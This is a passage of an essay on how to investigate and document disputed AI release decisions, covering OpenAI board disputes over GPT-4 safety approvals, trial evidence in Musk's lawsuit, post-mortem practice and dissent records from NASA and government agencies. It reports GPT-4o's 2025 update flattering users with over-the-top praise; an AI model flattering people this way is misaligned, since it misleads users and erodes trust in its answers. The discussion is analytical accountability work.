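Nolan's summary of the release also contains a small error. She writes that OpenAI "eventually" rolled out a partial version, but the smallest model came out with the announcement. OpenAI may also have edited its 2025 text after publishing it. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the key phrase as "caution disproportionate to their apparent power", while the current page has "outsized caution", as Nolan's article did on 7 March 2025. This difference in wording hardly matters, but checking whether the company also changed its account of the release, for example by adding the word "initially", would require dated copies of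 the page.

### Disputed approvals for GPT-4

The disputes over GPT-4 are harder to check because most of the documents are still inside OpenAI and Microsoft. Former directors and staff described three of them to reporters in 2026.

According to this account, Altman assured the directors at a December 2022 board meeting that a safety panel had approved various features of the upcoming GPT-4 model. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

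Toner checked Altman's statement against the documentation, as an investigator would, and the result is stronger evidence than a memory of having felt misled. But outsiders have only a report of what the documentation contained. Unless someone took minutes, the only evidence of what Altman said in the meeting is the memory of the people who heard him. Even if they remember his words correctly, the paperwork can't show whether he knew he was wrong, because a colleague might have told him the approvals were complete.

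The second dispute began when an employee took McCauley aside as she left that meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. According to the account given to reporters, Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. "It just was kind of completely ignored," said Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI.

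After Daniel Kokotajlo complained publicly in June 2024 about an untested GPT-4 in Bing, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the Indian tests had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft later corrected this, acknowledging that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand.

Microsoft's correction is the best evidence in this dispute because the company had nothing obvious to gain from it. An investigator who had accepted the earlier denial would have marked a true complaint as refuted. The spokesman may not have been lying, since he may have repeated what the first colleague he asked told him. A denial is more useful if the investigator also asks who checked and which records they looked at.

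One version of the story involves an early ChatGPT and the other an early GPT-4 inside Bing, though both may describe the same test. Microsoft's deployment logs would show which model people in India used and when, but not when Altman found out. It is therefore still unclear whether he kept the matter from the board or hadn't yet heard of it.

The third dispute concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, and here there is a written reply. Sutskever wrote in his memos that Altman told Murati in 2023 that the model didn't need safety approval, citing Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. Murati asked Kwon about this on the company's Slack, and he answered, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression." A representative for OpenAI later said the matter was "not a big deal".

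In a 2026 deposition (questioning under oath before a trial), Murati gave evidence about what appears to be the same episode. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth when he said the legal department had cleared the model to skip the safety board. She said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

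People tend to drop the phrase "as you understand it" when they repeat the exchange. Peters, for example, used the headline *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*. Murati's answer and Kwon's message together make it very likely that what Altman told her was wrong, but they don't rule out that he had misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer rather than lied. To check, an investigator would have to ask Kwon what he had said to Altman and look for messages between the two men from before Murati's question.

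In its response, OpenAI disputes the importance of this exchange but not the facts. The timeline can therefore record the exchange as documented and mark only its significance as disputed.

Some of the criticism of how OpenAI handled safety was also recorded at the time. After the GPT-4 release, Jan Leike emailed members of the board that OpenAI "has been going off the rails on its mission", with products and revenue first and safety third. He made a similar complaint in public when he resigned in May 2024. The email shows that he held this view about a year before he resigned, which counts against dismissing his public statement as bitterness about leaving.

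Another dispute is over how much computing power OpenAI gave the team that Leike and Sutskever led. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it put the real share at between 1% and 2%, which OpenAI disputes. Nolan reports that about half a dozen people had already told Fortune that the company never kept the promise. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the two groups of sources overlap. OpenAI's allocation logs would settle the dispute by showing the actual share.

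### What the dissenters' records rest on

In autumn 2023, at the request of fellow directors, Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with explanatory text and help from like-minded colleagues. Some images were phone photographs of a screen, apparently so that the company's devices would not record the copying. One memo opens by listing "Lying" first among the behaviours that Altman supposedly showed consistently.

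The memos are unusually good evidence of what the dissenters believed before they acted, but weaker evidence that those beliefs were true, because much of the material was secondhand. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the board's decision. In his own October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that Murati had given him most of the screenshots and that he had not checked some of the allegations with the people they concerned.

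The GPT-4 Turbo episode shows how evidence can look stronger than it is when several accounts share one source. The episode appears in Sutskever's memo, Murati's deposition and the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman, but all three go back to Murati. The only independent evidence is Kwon's own reply on Slack. Anyone building a timeline should enter that reply as the record and list the other three as accounts of the episode.

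"Everything I shared was accurate," Murati told reporters. Accurate messages can still mislead if someone has picked them from several years of conversation. Sutskever was writing to persuade directors who were already worried, and Toner and McCauley took the memos as confirmation of what they had come to believe. None of them had much reason to look for occasions when Altman had passed on bad news promptly. Murati said in her deposition that her criticism of Altman was entirely about management, so she may have drawn a milder conclusion from the material, most of which she supplied, than the people who used it did.

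Bloomberg Government reports that Sutskever testified he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, which would date them to late 2022. The memos date from the following autumn. Because it is easy to remember a doubt as older than it was, an investigator would want a message from late 2022.

For years Dario Amodei kept detailed notes on Altman and Greg Brockman under the heading "My Experience with OpenAI", marked as private. They are part of more than 200 pages of documents that his colleagues later passed around. The notes could help show whether Anthropic's founders turned against Altman only once they had a rival company to promote. If the notes are reliably dated to before the founders left in 2020, the anger in them came before the rival company. But a person can add to a running file at any time, so a historian should examine the original file and its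 earlier saved versions before relying on the dates.

One episode in the notes is easier to check than most. In 2019, OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, and Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top item was a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company would stop competing with a safety-minded rival close to building AGI and help it instead. In June, Amodei discovered that the deal now let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger, which in his view betrayed most of the charter. Amodei recalls reading the provision aloud to Altman after Altman denied it existed, then making another colleague confirm it. Altman doesn't remember this.

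Here the contract can settle whether the provision existed, and drafts would show when it appeared. Whether the conversation took place is a separate question, and only one of the two people recalls it. The colleague Amodei brought in is the obvious next witness, and an investigator could ask them about the meeting without showing them the notes.

Semafor quotes a description of the two collections as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The reporters who read them found no single decisive document. Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people, but that might have been a misunderstanding, and so might each of the other alleged incidents. Ten second-hand stories from the same few colleagues also don't establish ten separate incidents.

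Murati, Sutskever and Amodei have all since led AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which is a reason to discount their recollections more than what they wrote at the time.

### What Musk's lawsuit brought out

The first phase of Musk's case against OpenAI ended without a decision on who had told the truth. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that he had sued too late, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Jurors who agreed on that point were instructed to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

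The jury was advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its verdict. The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports an appeal, but Musk had only announced one. Months later he had still not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal article. His competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing, alongside court-ordered mediation. Nobody can fairly cite the verdict as a finding on whether Altman was honest.

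The evidence is more useful to a historian than the verdict. In a US civil case each side can make the other hand over relevant documents, including ones not written for publication. Brockman had to read from his diary in court. In 2017, while the founders were arguing about OpenAI's structure, he had written that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed its form three months later, "then it was a lie". In another entry he asked what would get him to a billion dollars.

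Those lines probably wouldn't have come out in an interview, and they help with an older dispute. According to Amodei's notes, Brockman said that he wanted "money and power", which Brockman denies. The diary gives some support to the part about money, but in another entry Brockman wrote that he would be happy not to get rich as long as nobody else did. People use diaries to try out thoughts they may reject the next day, so quotations from diaries need their surrounding context more than quotations from most documents do.

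The oath helps less than the documents do, though it makes a false answer risky and obliges people who would otherwise have stayed silent to reply. Witnesses can still guess under oath. Nadella, for example, testified that jealousy or miscommunication must have been behind Altman's removal, just after explaining that nobody would give him the details. The timeline should mark that answer as his inference.

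Witnesses under oath also describe the same event differently. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board, Khaleej Times reports. Toner testified that she learned of the launch on Twitter and wasn't surprised. They agree on the important fact, that nobody had told the board. The directors' messages from that week could show whether they were alarmed by the launch or resigned to it. Zilis's stronger version particularly needs that check because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

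Lawyers ask for documents that bear on their legal claims and show the court the ones that help their side, so the trial evidence was not chosen to give a history of OpenAI's safety decisions. Musk's lawyers had to persuade jurors that Altman had betrayed a charity, and they used evidence from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The disputed safety approval was useful for that attack, but neither side needed to show whether GPT-4 Turbo was safe to release, so neither needed to call the people who had tested it.

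OpenAI's lawyers, in turn, selected evidence to portray Musk as having sought control for himself, and they argued that he had once proposed a for-profit structure too. Because of the time limit on his claims, they also had good reason to bring out old correspondence about what he knew and when. Musk said he grasped the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, so the case depended partly on whether he was right about what he had understood earlier. Jurors had to weigh his recollection against the records, but they saw only those the lawyers had presented.

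The trial exhibits probably don't include messages that embarrassed both sides or interested neither. They probably also omit most legal advice, which companies can usually withhold. That omission matters when the dispute is over what a general counsel told his chief executive. If the mediation succeeds, the parties will settle in private, and the mediator will tell the court only whether they met and whether they reached agreement. Historians who use the exhibits should therefore find the full document behind every extract that a lawyer read aloud, then ask the people named in it for the messages that neither side used.

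## Writing the post-mortem: how objections are described

An objection can appear in both the interviews and the records and still be left out of the written account. Software companies often describe their failures in blameless post-mortems, which explain what happened without accusing anyone. AI companies hire many of the same engineers and tend to do the same. The method suits a server crash better than a disputed launch, where a tester may have advised against the release and an executive may have gone ahead anyway.

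### How a blameless post-mortem works

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large computer systems, gives three main aims for a postmortem: to document the incident, to understand every contributing cause, and to take steps to make a repeat less likely. People writing a postmortem assume that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. Google's reason is that people who expect colleagues to shame them for a mistake will keep the next problem to themselves.

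Google's *Example Postmortem* shows the usual parts of a post-mortem. In its fictional incident, a search engine for Shakespeare's works goes down for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet causes a surge in queries. The document summarizes the incident, then describes the effect on users, the causes, and how staff noticed and fixed the problem. It then lists repairs, each with an owner, and the lessons about what went well, what went wrong and where the team got lucky. A minute-by-minute timeline follows.

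That timeline does name people. At 15:21, jennifer and docbrown decide to add computing capacity. Thirteen minutes later, an entry records that the calculation for this step was wrong by a factor of about ten, without naming anyone. So even Google's model post-mortem includes most names but omits the name of the person a reader might blame.

John Allspaw, an engineer who helped to popularise the practice at the online marketplace Etsy, explains his version in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap. Engineers whose actions contributed to a failure describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they had assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Allspaw argues that an engineer who expects a reprimand will leave out the details, so managers will know less about how people really work and the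 same failure will happen again. He thinks engineers are still accountable, because they have to help prevent a repeat. He also wants investigators to look for the "second story" by asking why an action made sense to the person who took it, rather than what that person should have done.

These are mostly arguments from experience. Google credits its post-mortems with reducing its outages but offers no comparison with a company that didn't write them. A later chapter in Google's workbook, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, describes one suggestive case in which an automated process erased the disks of a whole class of Google's machines around the world. A similar incident three years later did far less damage, which Google attributes to the repairs listed in the first post-mortem.

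### What happens to the objector

Nobody at Google wanted those disks erased, so no objector could be left out of the account. A disputed release is different because somebody chose it, perhaps after hearing reasons not to. The objection was part of the information that person had, so writers who assume the person did the right thing with that information also assume the person handled the objection correctly, which is the main question.

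Google's workbook presents an example of the problem as good practice. After an outage, a fictional vice-president called Ash says that someone must have known beforehand that the plan was a bad idea, and asks, "why didn't you listen to that person?" An engineer called Dana instead suggests asking "generically" whether there were warning signs, and why people might have dismissed them.

Dana has a point. Ash has no evidence that anyone knew, and "must have known" is typical of hindsight bias. But Dana's version also leaves out whether a particular person objected and what reply they got, which is worth finding out. She could have asked, "Did anyone recommend against this, what reasons did they give, and who answered them?" Asking this wouldn't accuse anyone, and the answer may well be that no one objected.

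Leaving out names after an outage also usually protects the engineer who typed the wrong command, but after a disputed release it protects whoever had the power to overrule the tester. The tester also loses credit for noticing the problem.

Public post-mortems are even more likely than internal ones to omit objections. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* (2021), from a consulting firm that Allspaw co-founded, explains that companies publish them mainly to restore confidence. Public relations, legal or marketing staff often write, edit or approve them. An internal write-up may describe the options people discussed and the dilemmas they faced, while a public one typically contains an apology, a technical cause and a promise. 18F's *Incident reports*, a guide from a US government technology team, recommends nearly the same structure: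 apologise, show that you understand what happened, and explain how you will make it less likely to happen again. A writer can follow all three steps without having a reason to mention that a colleague objected.

Not everyone in the field thinks names should go. In Adaptive Capacity Labs' *The Multiple Audiences and Purposes of Post-Incident Reviews* (2018), the firm suggests testing a review by checking whether it describes what specific, named people did, and who proposed which explanation, including the explanations that led nowhere. If it doesn't, the firm thinks its writers probably weren't trying to produce much insight. On this view, "blameless" is about what happens to people afterwards and has little to do with whether their names appear. Google's handbook has a story that fits. In 2014 an engineer told a company-wide meeting how his release had taken down a critical service for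 four minutes, and he received applause and two bonuses. (He had also fixed it very quickly, which must have helped.)

### Roles, reasons and dates

A writer can avoid both accusation and vagueness by recording each person's role, what they proposed, the reasons they gave, the reply and the date. Take the invented company that withdrew its model because of dangerous medical advice. A blaming account might read, "Dan ignored the tester because he only cared about his launch date." A vague one might read, "Our process gave too little weight to early signals." A more useful version would be:

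> On 4 March a safety tester told the launch meeting that the model's medical score had fallen from 78 to 71. She says she asked for another week to investigate the drop, and she described the request in a message that afternoon. The launch lead does not remember the request. The tester says that he asked whether the drop exceeded normal variation, that she said she did not know, and that the group moved on to pricing without deciding.

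This version is fairer to both of them. It also suggests a fix, since someone could have calculated the normal variation before the meeting.

Colleagues will still recognise people who are identified only by role, because a product usually has just one launch lead and a safety team may be small enough to give away who the tester was. The company can keep names in the internal copy and use roles in the public one, provided the objection and the reply are the same in both. Some objectors will want to be named publicly, so the writer should ask them.

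Another drawback is that managers who know a post-mortem may print their replies could start answering objections by phone, or give in to every objection, however weak. Writers can reduce the second risk by mentioning earlier launches that went ahead despite similar objections and turned out fine.

### OpenAI's two posts on the GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing its flattering update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. On 29 April it published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post in which it blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term user feedback. The post did not mention any employee's doubts about the update. Willison (2025) called this first post "relatively thin".

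The follow-up of 2 May was much better. OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Test scores had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their unease alone. It chose to launch, which it now described as "the wrong call".

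OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing an overruled objection a week after the release, when outsiders had no obvious way to learn of it, and for describing the kind of dilemma that companies usually keep to internal write-ups. Two former employees welcomed the post in remarks collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*. Ryan Lowe, who had recently been criticising the company, was glad that it had shared more, and Steven Adler respected it for admitting plainly that it had run no tests for sycophancy. Such admissions can also be expensive if a company is sued. By February 2026 a California judge had ruled that 13 lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users should be combined, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. A lawyer preparing for cases like those might have cut the words "the wrong call" from the post.

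The post is less informative about people. It uses "we" both for whoever decided to launch and for whoever should have paid closer attention to the testers, so readers can't tell who made the decision, how many testers were uneasy, or whether any of them asked for a delay. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025), by four former US government technologists, listed some of these gaps. They asked who was accountable for authorising the release, what the approval process had been, and what internal reports of flattery existed. They also pointed out that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

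Whether OpenAI made the wrong call, given what it knew in April, depends partly on how strong a warning the testers' unease was at the time. Their unease looks prophetic now, but OpenAI's post does not include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that then went well. By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. The testers' feeling about the last one was a weak warning if they thought all five felt slightly off, but a strong one if they had said so only once. A log of every hands-on test would show how often they had raised this concern.

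OpenAI had a firmer reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on the outcome. It had published guidelines against its models flattering users, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", yet none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Good scores on those tests therefore couldn't show that the update wasn't sycophantic.

### What employees told The New York Times

In November 2025 The New York Times published a longer account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025; title from a reprint). The newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The story does not give the size of either group, so readers can't judge how far OpenAI influenced the overall picture.

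OpenAI called the update HH internally. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the last check before launch. One member told the newspaper that the team had said HH felt off because it did too much to keep a conversation going and praised the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

That may be compatible with OpenAI's statement that nobody "explicitly flagged" sycophancy in hands-on testing, although the two seem to conflict. The story doesn't date the Slack channel beyond placing it before the launch decision, and a channel about GPT-4o in general would fit OpenAI's remark that staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI may also have meant only the testers' written results, in which case Slack messages wouldn't count.

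OpenAI wrote that some testers were more concerned about a change in "tone and style". Excessive praise is a matter of tone, so the testers may have described sycophancy without using the word. The team member was also speaking months later, when HH was known as the sycophantic update, and may have remembered the complaint as more specific than it was.

The two accounts probably describe different parts of the same process, but someone who read only OpenAI's post would conclude that no one had identified the problem before launch. If the channel was discussing HH before 25 April, some staff had identified it, and OpenAI's sentence would be true only in a narrow sense. The date of the channel and its first few messages would settle this. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy in June 2026, so the messages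 and their dates may become public.

The accounts also differ on why OpenAI launched the model. The company cited positive signals from users who had tried it. Four employees told the newspaper that these users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back every day. Daily and weekly return rates had by then become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the things the company measures in such trials, but someone reading it would think that OpenAI had mistaken flattery for quality. A reader of the newspaper might suspect that the company wanted the extra use. Neither account shows which figure persuaded whoever made the decision.

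Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a decision that the post-mortem omits. OpenAI wrote that it had restored an earlier version with "more balanced" responses. This was the late March version, which the company kept for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Yet Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the newspaper counts the March version as one of them. "More balanced" was a fair comparison with HH, but someone decided not to go back further, and an investigator would want to know whether anyone objected.

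Some of the warnings were much older. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, worried about Replika, a chatbot companion app that used the company's technology. She tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Colleagues argued about Replika in memos and on Slack, and some said that adults should be free to do as they liked. Krueger has since said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The memos could confirm that she isn't relying on hindsight. They would show that staff foresaw emotional dependence on chatbots, though not that anyone predicted what happened in April 2025.

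Objections can also grow as people retell them. In OpenAI's post, testers thought the model felt slightly off. In the newspaper, the team found it too eager to praise, and performance metrics then "won out over vibes". By February 2026 The Decoder, citing the newspaper, wrote that a team had warned of sycophancy and that management "overrode those concerns because engagement metrics took priority". This last version may be true, but it rests on no new witness. A company that publishes a vague account of an objection makes this kind of drift more likely. (OpenAI's Hugging Face report named no objectors either, and a month later Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which staff worried about poor monitoring of models during testing.)

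### Anthropic's post-mortem of three bugs

In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three separate bugs, which had appeared close together, had caused its Claude models to give some users worse answers. In the passages Willison quotes, the company wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules, which limit how and when engineers can look at users' conversations, also made the reports harder to investigate.

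At both companies, test results made the model look better than it was, and people who had used it (expert testers at OpenAI, customers at Anthropic) noticed problems before they showed up in the scores. But OpenAI described a choice it could have made differently, while Anthropic, in these passages, described the limits of its tests and its access rules.

Much of that difference is reasonable. Nobody has to approve a bug, so there may have been no objection to overrule. Still, somebody at Anthropic had to judge when the complaints were serious enough to investigate. A fuller account would give the date when staff first saw the complaints, the role of whoever assessed them, and whether any employee argued early on that the users were right. Because the privacy explanation is believable and reflects well on the company, it is worth asking how long the delay lasted and whether anyone could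 have granted an exception.

### Rules for drafting

The writer should quote the objection in the objector's own words, along with the reply. OpenAI quoted only one word, "felt", and much of the uncertainty about the update comes from not knowing the rest of the sentence. One message from a tester would have shown whether the complaint was about style or flattery. Google's workbook recommends summarising long chat transcripts in the post-mortem and linking to the unedited originals, which also lets colleagues check that quotations are fair. If nobody wrote down a spoken objection, the writer can quote the objector's recollection of it and give the date of the interview.

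Before publication, everyone whose objection or decision appears in the account should be able to check the passage about them. Google advises including all participants in the writing, and its handbook has teams file a post-mortem once "those involved are satisfied" with it. These practices cover current staff. Former staff can no longer open the draft, so the writer has to send them the passage and the paragraphs on either side, because an accurate sentence can mislead in the wrong place. Two weeks is probably long enough for a reply. Any release from their confidentiality agreements should cover this reply too.

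Reviewers can correct facts and add a short reply in their own words, but they shouldn't be able to veto the text. The launch lead gets the same rights as the tester. If everyone must be satisfied before publication, the most stubborn person, often the one with the most to lose, can hold out until the wording is vague enough to suit them. The published version should give the result of the review, for example that two of the three testers checked the passage and the third did not answer.

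When people still disagree, the writer should print both versions, along with what the records show and what evidence would settle the disagreement. In OpenAI's case this might have taken two sentences, one on what the team believed it had warned about and one on what the written test results contained. Including them would have made the newspaper's story much less damaging, though the post would have been slightly less tidy.

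Corrections to a post-mortem should carry dates and leave the original text in place. OpenAI did this fairly well in the spring of 2025 by publishing its fuller account as a new post and leaving the first one up, so anyone can see what it added. It also labelled its explanation of the cause as an early assessment, though the post has no later entry confirming or revising it. If OpenAI finds that the Slack channel predated the launch, it should keep the original sentence and add a dated note beneath it giving the new finding and its source. If an objector comes forward after publication, perhaps because a contract has expired or a lawsuit has ended, the company should likewise add their reply, with a date, to the page that people already cite, since few readers of the original will look for a second one.

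## Recording dissent while the decision is still open

A dissent record is a written objection made while the decision is still open, kept with its reasons and the reply to it. It limits hindsight bias because it records what the objector knew and expected before anyone learned the outcome. If an objector instead comes forward years later, the company can add a dated note to its post-mortem, but that note will rest on memory. A dissent record also stays in the files after its author has resigned, signed a restrictive contract or stopped responding to inquiries.

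### The parts of a record

In the invented case of the model withdrawn for dangerous medical advice, the only trace of the tester's request for another week was a message to a friend. She could have filed this instead:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The fall in the medical score from 78 to 71 may be a real loss of accuracy. |
| Evidence | One test run on 4 March, log attached. I don't yet know the normal variation between runs. |
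| Predicted consequence | I think there is a 30% chance that we will have to withdraw the model within three months because of its medical answers. |
| Requested action | Delay the launch by a week so that I can repeat the test five times. |
| Reply | Launch lead: Declined. The other scores rose, and we can withdraw the model within a day if we see problems. |
| Dates | Filed 4 March, 15:30. Reply 5 March, 10:00. |
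| Who may read it | The launch team and the safety committee now; any later investigator. |

People most often leave out the prediction, because it can turn out wrong. But without it, almost any later trouble will seem to confirm the objection. Because she recorded her estimate as 30%, colleagues also can't claim afterwards that she had been certain. The requested action matters because it gives an executive something to accept or refuse, which "I'm worried" does not.

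The reply protects Dan, the launch lead, as much as it protects her. He may have had a good reason to go ahead, but six months after a failure, few people will believe that unless he wrote it down at the time. Someone who thinks the company is being too cautious can use the same form to object to a delay.

The last entry affects all the others, so people need to know who the readers will be before they start.

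### The objection to launching Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster, and the engineers feared that the rings would seal too slowly in the cold. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature at the coldest previous launch. The overnight forecast was well below freezing.

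Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged this advice on a conference call. Thiokol's managers asked for a break and talked among themselves for about half an hour. They then recommended launching, and a vice-president signed and faxed the new advice. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

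That June, a presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reported that the officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch, or that its engineers still opposed it. The Marshall managers had dealt with the objection themselves instead of passing it up to those officials.

The commission learned of the dispute partly because McDonald attended a closed session two weeks after the accident, heard a NASA manager give what he considered an incomplete answer, and spoke up. The commission then questioned the other participants and collected the charts that the engineers had faxed that evening. It also obtained a July 1985 memo in which Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, warned a Thiokol vice-president that a joint failure could cost lives. Thiokol later took responsibilities away from both men, but restored McDonald's after members of Congress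 protested.

The engineers' charts contained a claim, evidence and a request, which is most of what a dissent record needs. Their dissent failed because it could reach the top officials only through the managers who had argued against it. Their argument would also have been much stronger if it had covered every flight. That night's discussion centred on flights with damaged O-rings, one of which had launched at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain much. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had O-ring damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below.

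The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the documents and interview transcripts that investigators had deposited in the National Archives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, including those on what to report upwards. She wrote that she had expected to find them knowingly breaking safety rules to meet a schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had repeatedly judged damage to the O-rings acceptable, and each flight that returned safely made the next judgement easier. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

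If Vaughan is right, better communication the night before the Challenger launch might not have stopped it, because the engineers were arguing against a standard they had helped set. She could make this case only because the archives held records of the earlier, undisputed decisions as well as the final dispute. If an AI company keeps objections but discards the routine approvals around them, a later historian could blame a single meeting for a problem that may have built up over many decisions.

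### NASA, the nuclear regulator and the State Department

NASA's rules for space flight projects now directly address the problem of 1986. The 2012 edition, NPR 7120.5E, gives each team member three choices: agree, disagree but support the decision, or raise a dissenting opinion. If there is time, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations, and a representative of each view approves it. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also notified, so the objection can't stop with a manager who has lost patience with it. Management's decision goes to the dissenter in writing and into the project's records. The dissenter may appeal as far as the head of NASA.

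In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded themselves as "no-go" for a flight of the shuttle Discovery. They worried that foam would break off the fuel tank, as it had in 2003 when it destroyed the shuttle Columbia. The head of NASA, Michael Griffin, overruled the two men, who chose not to appeal because the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery came home safely, but that does not show that their objection was wrong. Because they put their reasons in writing, others can judge the objection without relying on the result.

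The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two procedures for employees who disagree. An employee asked to approve a draft can file a non-concurrence, which goes with the draft to the person who will sign it. A differing professional opinion usually challenges a position the agency has already taken. A panel of three colleagues examines it, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the seats. A senior official then decides in writing, and the employee can appeal.

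Michael Peck had been the agency's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. In 2013 he filed a differing opinion arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that vital equipment could survive an earthquake on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. By then he had moved to another post, but anyone can still read his argument and the agency's reasons for rejecting it. The process took about 14 months, while OpenAI reportedly squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week, so the non-concurrence is a more useful model for AI releases.

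The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send policy disagreements to the department's leaders without their superiors' approval. The Policy Planning Staff, an office that advises the secretary of state, must normally send them a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The department's rules forbid reprisals.

According to press reports from the 2010s, staff usually sent about four or five dissent messages a year, though many people may sign one. In 2016, 51 diplomats signed a message urging military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy did not change. About 1,000 people signed one against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, and his press secretary responded that they should "get with the program" or leave. In 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and his colleagues objected to US silence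 about killings by the Pakistani army, and Blood soon lost his post.

A low number of messages could mean that diplomats mostly agree, that they settle disputes in conversation, or that they fear being treated as Blood was. To tell these apart, a department would have to survey people who considered writing and decided against it. The number of policies changed is also a poor measure of the channel, because some objections are wrong and should be rejected.

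In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. It fell a month later. A House committee subpoenaed the message in 2023. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, resisted, arguing that diplomats would stop using the channel if they expected Congress to read their messages. The department eventually let committee members see a version without the signatories' names, which gave investigators the warning and its date while protecting the people who sent it. The compromise would have caused less trouble if the department had settled its terms before anyone wrote the message.

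### What AI companies' safety frameworks require

The large AI developers have written policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. These policies cover the company's own findings in detail, but they address staff disagreement mostly in their provisions on non-compliance.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 let employees anonymously report possible breaches to the executive in charge of the policy, and promised to protect them from retaliation. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team that looks for flaws in Anthropic's safety reports, said in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, that the company also had to ask its own teams to criticize those reports. He called this requirement an internal review mandate.

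Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires risk reports in which the company explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic aims to have credible outsiders review these reports. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose its directors, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. The people who wrote a risk report therefore can't choose a sympathetic reviewer on their own.

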